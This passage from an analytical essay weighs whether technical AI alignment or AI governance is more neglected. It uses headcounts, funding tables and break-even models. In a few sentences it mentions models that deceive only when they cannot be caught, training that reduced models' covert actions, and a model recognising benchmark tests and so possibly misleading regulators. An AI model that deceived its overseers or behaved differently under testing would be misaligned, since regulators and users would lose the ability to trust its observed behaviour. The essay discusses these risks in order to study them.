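| Help it, in proportion to their number | 100 | 265 |

The expansion lowers the value of joining an outside group by about a third if officials replace outsiders, but raises it by more than two and a half times if officials make outsiders' work more useful. The last row is optimistic because it assumes that a regulator with twice as many staff can act on twice as many good suggestions. Still, the choice between rows affects this value far more than whether CAISSI has 23 staff or 43.

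A nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities comes closest to the first row of the table, because it may repeat what the British institute does. It can still be valuable as a check on a government that has reasons to keep quiet. Groups that find and report violations belong in the last row, at least in Europe. Gao describes three new channels to the AI Office, for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on others' models, and reports from whistleblowers. If the office mostly responds to complaints, a small group that documents a violation carefully could direct the attention of officials who can fine the developer.

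Work to create or expand a regulator has a different kind of value, which comes from the official work it adds. Suppose a campaign takes five person-years and raises by 10 percentage points the chance that the European unit grows from 36 to 160 people for five years. The expected gain is 62 person-years of official work, or about 12 for each person-year of campaigning. A donor who treats officials only as competitors would miss this gain, because the campaign's success would make the field look more crowded.

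A bigger agency helps only if it is trying to solve the problem. Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and Congress split it up partly because the two jobs conflicted. CAISI's official remit has a similar mix. It tests American AI systems for dangers, but must also help ensure American dominance of international standards and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Any of its staff who spent their time resisting European safety rules would make the work of outside groups harder, so a count of government capacity should leave them out.

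## Which is more neglected, technical alignment or governance

By most counts, governance work is more neglected than technical research, though usually by a factor of less than two. People who argue about the ranking rarely rely on these counts. They mostly disagree about whether alignment research can succeed in time and how much work companies and governments will do on their own.

### The case that governance is more neglected

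Dickens makes the claim most directly in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), where he writes that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research. In his review for Rethink Priorities, he found a more specific shortage, of advocacy and communication aimed at getting policies implemented.

The claim is stronger for advocacy than for governance as a whole. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 79 FTE at organisations that McAleese labelled as advocacy and 604 in technical research, 7.6 times as many. But some parts of technical research have even fewer FTE than advocacy, with 11 in AI control and 8 in agent foundations, so comparing advocacy with all of technical research shows little about which field is more neglected.

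Some of the gap in advocacy is deliberate. According to Manifund, the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund does not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Supporters of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that ran out of money in 2025, blamed funders for holding advocacy to too high a standard, as well as the group's own hiring mistakes. If funders are right that some campaigns do harm, the low headcount partly reflects caution rather than missed opportunities.

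Dickens also has reasons unrelated to headcount. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) he preferred policy because he saw a "disturbingly high probability" that researchers would not solve alignment before superintelligent AI arrives. This is an argument about tractability, and it could still hold if governance had twice as many people as technical research. A year later he was aiming for a global ban on superintelligent AI until somebody proves it safe. He expects the push for a pause to fail and favours it only because the alternatives look worse to him, though he admits he has no strong argument for that judgement.

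The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, made a similar choice. After about a decade of work on the mathematical theory of agents, it moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Its plans for 2026 included more meetings with policymakers and a larger team to study how governments could enforce a global ban.

On headcount alone, MIRI should have stayed in agent foundations, where McAleese's 2025 table lists 8 other FTE, rather than moving to advocacy, where the table lists 74. It moved because it thinks the world's most urgent need is an "off switch" for advanced AI development, so its decision is evidence of what it considers important and tractable, not of which field has fewer people.

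Other arguments for governance concern the limits of technical research. Researchers outside the companies often lack access to the most advanced models, and a company may ignore a safeguard they invent if it takes time or money to use. Some alignment research may also help companies build more powerful systems sooner. Each of these problems would reduce the value of adding another technical researcher without changing how many there already are.

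Dickens's experience as a donor shows that governance groups can be short of a particular kind of money. Most of his charitable money is in a donor-advised fund, which cannot support political groups. He did not expect Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, to struggle for funding overall. But someone at the group told him that its political action committee, which funds election campaigns, depends on small donors because the law caps each donation.

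### Whether companies will pay for alignment anyway

Many supporters of governance work expect companies to pay for alignment because customers want products that follow instructions. If they are right, the count of technical resources should include companies' future spending on alignment, which would make governance look much more neglected.

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, supports this. RLHF came out of safety research, but it also made chatbots more useful, so companies adopted it though no law required it. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the number of papers on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

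Company research has moved in the same direction. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that leading companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and pre-release testing, and give less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Investors have also put about $268 million into five startups that *A genealogy of AI safety* counts as safety companies. About four fifths of that went to firms that mainly protect AI systems from attackers. Customers will pay for that protection, but it would not stop a system with the wrong aims.

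Customers can only reward safety that they can see. A model that deceives people only when it can avoid getting caught will look fine to them, so the company that sells it loses no business. Companies also change their minds about work that does not help their products. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align superintelligent systems and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. That same month, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

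Commercial pressure is therefore a good reason to discount technical work on visible faults, such as models that ignore instructions, but not research on hidden faults, which matter more for catastrophic risk.

### The case that technical work is more neglected

Few people argue outright that technical alignment is more neglected than governance. The main argument for this view rests on a prediction that governments and the public will work on governance as AI becomes more important, whether or not the AI safety field does. If so, a measure of how neglected governance is would also need to count the officials, lawyers and campaigners who will start working on it later.

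Matthew Barnett argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (late 2023) that people worried about AI had wrongly assumed society would ignore the danger. He gave a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He still wanted governance experts to improve the coming rules, and did not conclude that everyone should move into technical research. He was sceptical of campaigns that merely raise awareness.

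A commenter on *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* tested the prediction by looking at places where people worried about extinction had little influence. China regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 it required developers of generative AI to evaluate their training data and test their models for bad outputs. The European Union drafted its AI Act before many people had heard of extinction risk from AI. These examples show that governments regulate AI without help from the safety field.

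Governments may not regulate the catastrophic risks, though. The same commenter noted that China's testing standard does not focus on them, and thought that people worried about extinction had strongly influenced key parts of President Biden's executive order. Other commenters replied to Barnett that most of the recent progress would not have happened without a great deal of work by the safety community. If these commenters are right, governments will produce plenty of AI governance by default, but much less that addresses catastrophic risks.

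Since then, some AI rules have advanced and others have been revoked or blocked. *Position* (2024), a paper on why AI governance needs technical research and talent, cites a Stanford AI Index count showing that the number of AI-related laws rose from one in 2016 to 28. The EU can now enforce its rules on advanced models. But President Trump revoked Biden's order, and in 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required safety tests and a way to shut models down. The state passed a milder transparency law the next year.

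Governments also pay for a lot of technical work, and the prediction doesn't account for this. The eight main government sources of funding in *A genealogy of AI safety* provide about $339 million. The European AI Office, the only regulator among them, accounts for less than $10 million. Most of the rest comes from research funders and testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute ($159 million) and the British research agency ARIA ($74 million). These figures leave out the ordinary costs of ministries and legislatures, so they understate what governments spend on governance. Still, a donor who expects governments to crowd out governance charities should expect them to crowd out some technical charities too.

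The other argument for this ranking is that little of the safety work inside companies bears on catastrophe. Olson's 2026 column found that only 3.4% of staff at four leading developers work on safety, which suggests that companies do little safety work of any kind. Excluding company staff narrows the gap but does not reverse it. Without everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, McAleese's tables still list 514 technical and 469 non-technical FTE, a ratio of 1.1.

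### The measures side by side

The table shows the resources for technical work divided by those for governance. A ratio above 1 means governance has fewer resources and is therefore more neglected. Where no better count exists, the number of non-technical staff is used as a proxy for governance staff.

| Measurement choice | Ratio | More neglected | How firmly | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
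| Headcount, 2025 | 1.24–1.27 | Governance | Weakly | Counting people |
| Headcount, with three evaluation groups moved to governance | 0.9 | Technical | Weakly | Where the field begins and ends |
| Headcount, without staff of large AI developers | 1.1 | Governance | Barely | McAleese's tables |
| Headcount, with 500 post-training staff | 2.3 | Governance | Moderately, if their work counts | Where the field begins and ends |
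| Itemised grants, 2023 | 1.3 | Governance | Weakly | *A genealogy of AI safety* |
| Philanthropic money, 2026, identifiable grants only | 0.5–1.3 | Unclear | Not at all | Counting money spent each year |
| Money, 2025, with company safety staff all treated as technical | About 1 or more | Governance | Moderately | Counting money spent each year |
| Accumulated effort | 0.5–2.9 | Usually governance | Weakly | Yearly effort or accumulated effort |
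| All effort before a deadline in 2028 | 1.4 | Governance | Weakly | Yearly effort or accumulated effort |
| All effort before a deadline in 2038 | 0.7 | Technical | Weakly | Yearly effort or accumulated effort |
| Pledged money, if governance can use only a quarter of it | 1.9 | Governance | Weakly, since the money may not arrive | Money pledged but not yet spent |
| Headcount, with politically active citizens added to governance | 0.2 | Technical | Firmly, but only if citizens replace staff | Political attention as a resource |
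| Headcount, without government staff | 1.37 | Governance | Weakly | Counting people |
| The same, with 166 officials added to governance | 0.97 | Neither | Not at all | Government capacity beside that of other hazardous industries |

Governance comes out as more neglected in most rows, but the rows are not independent. Ten of the 14 rely on McAleese's headcount, so a mistake in it would affect all ten. The row for 2023 grants has the clearest available split of funding, with $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance, but funding has grown a lot since then.

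The ratios furthest from 1 all depend on claims that a better count could not settle. The 2.3 holds only if people who improve current products are also reducing catastrophic risk. The 2.9 for accumulated effort holds only if governance work loses its value much faster than technical research or governance staff grew by 71% a year. The 0.2 comes from counting each American who names technology as a top national problem as doing about two hours of useful work a year.

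Governance has a small edge in headcount, the measure that matters most to a jobseeker. The funding rows are less useful to a donor, because nobody knows how 65% of the 2025 philanthropic total was divided.

### The break-even condition

Importance and tractability also affect the value of the next unit of work. Write V for the importance of a field's problem, k for its tractability and R for the resources it already has. Under logarithmic returns the next unit does V × k ÷ R of good. With T for technical work and G for governance, the next unit does more good in technical work when

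(V_T × k_T) ÷ (V_G × k_G) > R_T ÷ R_G

The right side is 1.27 for the original 2025 headcount, so technical work has the higher marginal value only if its importance times tractability exceeds that of governance by more than 27%.

Small changes in judgement can change which field the next worker should choose. Suppose the two problems are equally important, and doubling the effort would solve 5% of the technical problem and 4% of the governance problem. The left side is then 1.25, so the next worker should choose governance. If the 5% were 5.1%, the left side would be 1.275 and the next worker should choose technical research. Nobody can estimate these percentages to within a tenth of a point, or even to within a factor of two.

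Dropping the assumption of logarithmic returns does not help much. If the value of the next unit falls as R^(−α), the right side becomes 1.27^α, which is 1.09 when α is 0.375 and 1.43 when α is 1.5.

The next table shows how large a ratio of resources would have to be to settle the question. It assumes that someone's best guess for the left side is 1, that they are 90% sure it lies within a given range around 1, and that their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

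| 90% range for the left side | Chance that governance is better at a ratio of 1.27 | Ratio that would make governance better with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| A third to 3 | 64% | 2.4 |
| A tenth to 10 | 57% | 6 |
| A thirtieth to 30 | 55% | 14 |

The widest range is not unreasonable, since 80,000 Hours considers even a factor of about 30 a close call. Even someone with the narrowest range would need a ratio of 2.4, and only the highest estimates of accumulated effort exceed that. With a range of a tenth to 10, the headcount raises the probability from 50% to 57%, roughly the shift a person might get from one informative conversation with someone in each field.

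A donor should consider how much better each option might be, as well as which is more likely to be better. Suppose the value of governance is certain, but nobody knows how tractable alignment is, so the left side is equally likely to be 0.2 or 5. Its average is 2.6, well above 1.27, so technical work does more good on average even though it has only an even chance of being better. If all the uncertainty were about governance instead, the same calculation would favour governance by even more.

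#### How hard alignment is

Beliefs about the difficulty of alignment can affect the choice between technical and governance work far more than headcounts do. Extra technical research helps most if alignment is moderately hard. If alignment is easy, companies will probably solve it anyway, and if it is too hard to solve in time, a few more researchers won't change that. Governance work could be useful in all three cases. For example, it could prevent misuse if alignment is easy and slow down development if alignment is hard.

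Suppose the three cases are equally likely, governance is equally valuable in each, and technical research helps only in the middle one. Technical research must then have at least 3.8 times the importance and tractability of governance to break even. It could well meet that threshold, because solving a moderately hard alignment problem would remove one of the main dangers.

But governance has a similar problem, because campaigners add little if governments would act anyway or if nothing could persuade them. If governance work also makes a difference in only one of three equally likely political situations, the two discounts cancel and the threshold returns to 1.27.

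People disagree just as much about importance. Dickens tentatively thinks a pause on advanced AI is the best way to deal with misuse, conflict and the gradual loss of human influence, as well as misalignment. If he is right, successful governance would solve a larger problem than successful alignment research. Someone who expects governments to regulate badly, or to use AI against their own citizens, would disagree.

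#### Choosing a project or a job

Dickens applies similar reasoning to the choice between funding AI safety and funding work to keep aligned AI from being bad for animals. He supposes that an AI system aligned with human wishes has a 20% chance of being bad for animals. Work to prevent this gets far less than 20% as much money as AI safety, so the next dollar might do more good there. He still gave to work on AI risk, because the particular projects he liked best seemed perhaps even more neglected.

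Jobseekers can account for their own abilities by multiplying the left side of the condition by how many times as much they would achieve in technical work as in governance. At a ratio of 1.27, someone who is twice as productive in technical research should choose it unless they think governance is at least 1.6 times as important and tractable. Many people's abilities differ by more than a factor of two, since few good machine learning researchers are also good lobbyists.

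### When each field needs the other

The break-even condition assumes that the value of work in one field does not depend on progress in the other. Some people object that technical research and governance are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other succeeds. If so, the ratio of resources between the two fields would be a poor guide to where the next dollar should go.

The objection is partly right, but some governance work could instead substitute for alignment research. Suppose researchers have a 30% chance of finding a reliable alignment method in time, and governance efforts have a 5% chance of success. The table shows how many percentage points the overall chance of safety rises when more work raises one of these chances by one point.

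| What safety requires | Gain from one more point for technical work | Gain from one more point for governance |
|---|---|---|
| Both must succeed | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Either is enough | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Rules that make companies use an alignment method belong in the first row, because they achieve nothing if the method does not exist. In this example, governance is less likely to succeed than technical alignment, so strengthening governance is worth six times as much as strengthening technical alignment.

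A permanent ban on superintelligence is closer to the second row, because a ban that held would remove the need to align a superintelligence, and successful alignment would make the ban less necessary. In this case, strengthening whichever effort is already more likely to succeed does more good, which makes technical work about 1.4 times as valuable as governance work. Moving from one row to the other changes the comparison by a factor of eight, far more than the ordinary headcount does. A temporary ban falls between the two rows, because it also gives researchers more time.

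#### A method that companies do not use

Suppose researchers might invent a method that would make advanced models safe but 10% more expensive to run. Five companies are developing such models, and one unsafe model is enough to cause a catastrophe. Each company has a 60% chance of adopting the method voluntarily. If they decide independently, the chance that all five adopt it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

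Suppose a safe outcome requires that a method be invented and that five companies, each deciding independently, all adopt it. If each company has a 60% chance of adopting the method, a research group that raises the chance of inventing it from 50% to 55% makes a safe outcome 0.4 percentage points more likely. A governance group that instead raises each company's chance of adoption to 65% adds 1.9 points, almost five times as much. If a law raised each company's chance to 95%, the probability that all five adopt the method would be 77%, and the same research group would add 3.9 points, ten times as much as before the law.

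Whether companies will adopt an alignment method without a law depends on how it affects their products. They adopted RLHF without one because it improved their products. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, released a training method that reduced models' covert actions about thirtyfold but did not eliminate them. If such training made models slower or less useful, a company that adopted it alone would lose customers to its rivals, whereas a law would hold all of them to the same requirement.

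#### A rule without the tools to enforce it

The converse can also happen. Suppose a law requires companies to test every advanced model for deception. They comply 90% of the time, but the tests catch only 10% of deceptive models, so the law stops 9% of them. Full compliance would raise this to 10%, while research that improved the tests enough to catch 30% would raise it to 27%.

A commenter on *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* doubted that governments would adopt good tests for deception, because researchers lacked the tools to catch the most dangerous cases. The commenter thought that, without much better interpretability, even the easy cases would require onerous tests.

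A regulator who relies on benchmarks could be misled about how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model recognises that it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a method that turns the model's internal activity into readable text. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the model recognised that it was being tested in 16–26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1% of real-world traffic. Without this kind of technical research, a regulator would not know they had been misled.

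#### What this means for the next dollar

If technical and governance work must both succeed, a donor can still rank them, but the ranking changes. The donor can account for this by multiplying the left side of the break-even condition by the chance that governance succeeds, divided by the chance that technical research succeeds. With the 5% and 30% above, this factor is one sixth, so at a ratio of 1.27, technical work needs 7.6 times the importance and tractability of governance to break even, instead of 1.27 times.

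The answer can therefore change quickly. Technical research becomes more valuable when a country passes a strong law, and getting companies to use alignment methods becomes more valuable once a cheap, reliable one exists. A donor who commits to one side for ten years cannot respond to such changes, and neither can a funder whose staff can assess only one kind of work.

Some people can contribute to both technical alignment and governance. In 1946, physicists including Robert Oppenheimer helped write the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a plan for international control of nuclear weapons. Writing the plan required their knowledge of how to make a bomb, but diplomats could not persuade the Soviet Union to accept the version the United States presented. *Position* argues that AI governance needs technical researchers for similar reasons. Negotiators may need engineers to work out how to verify that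 a rival country is obeying an AI treaty before they can agree to one.
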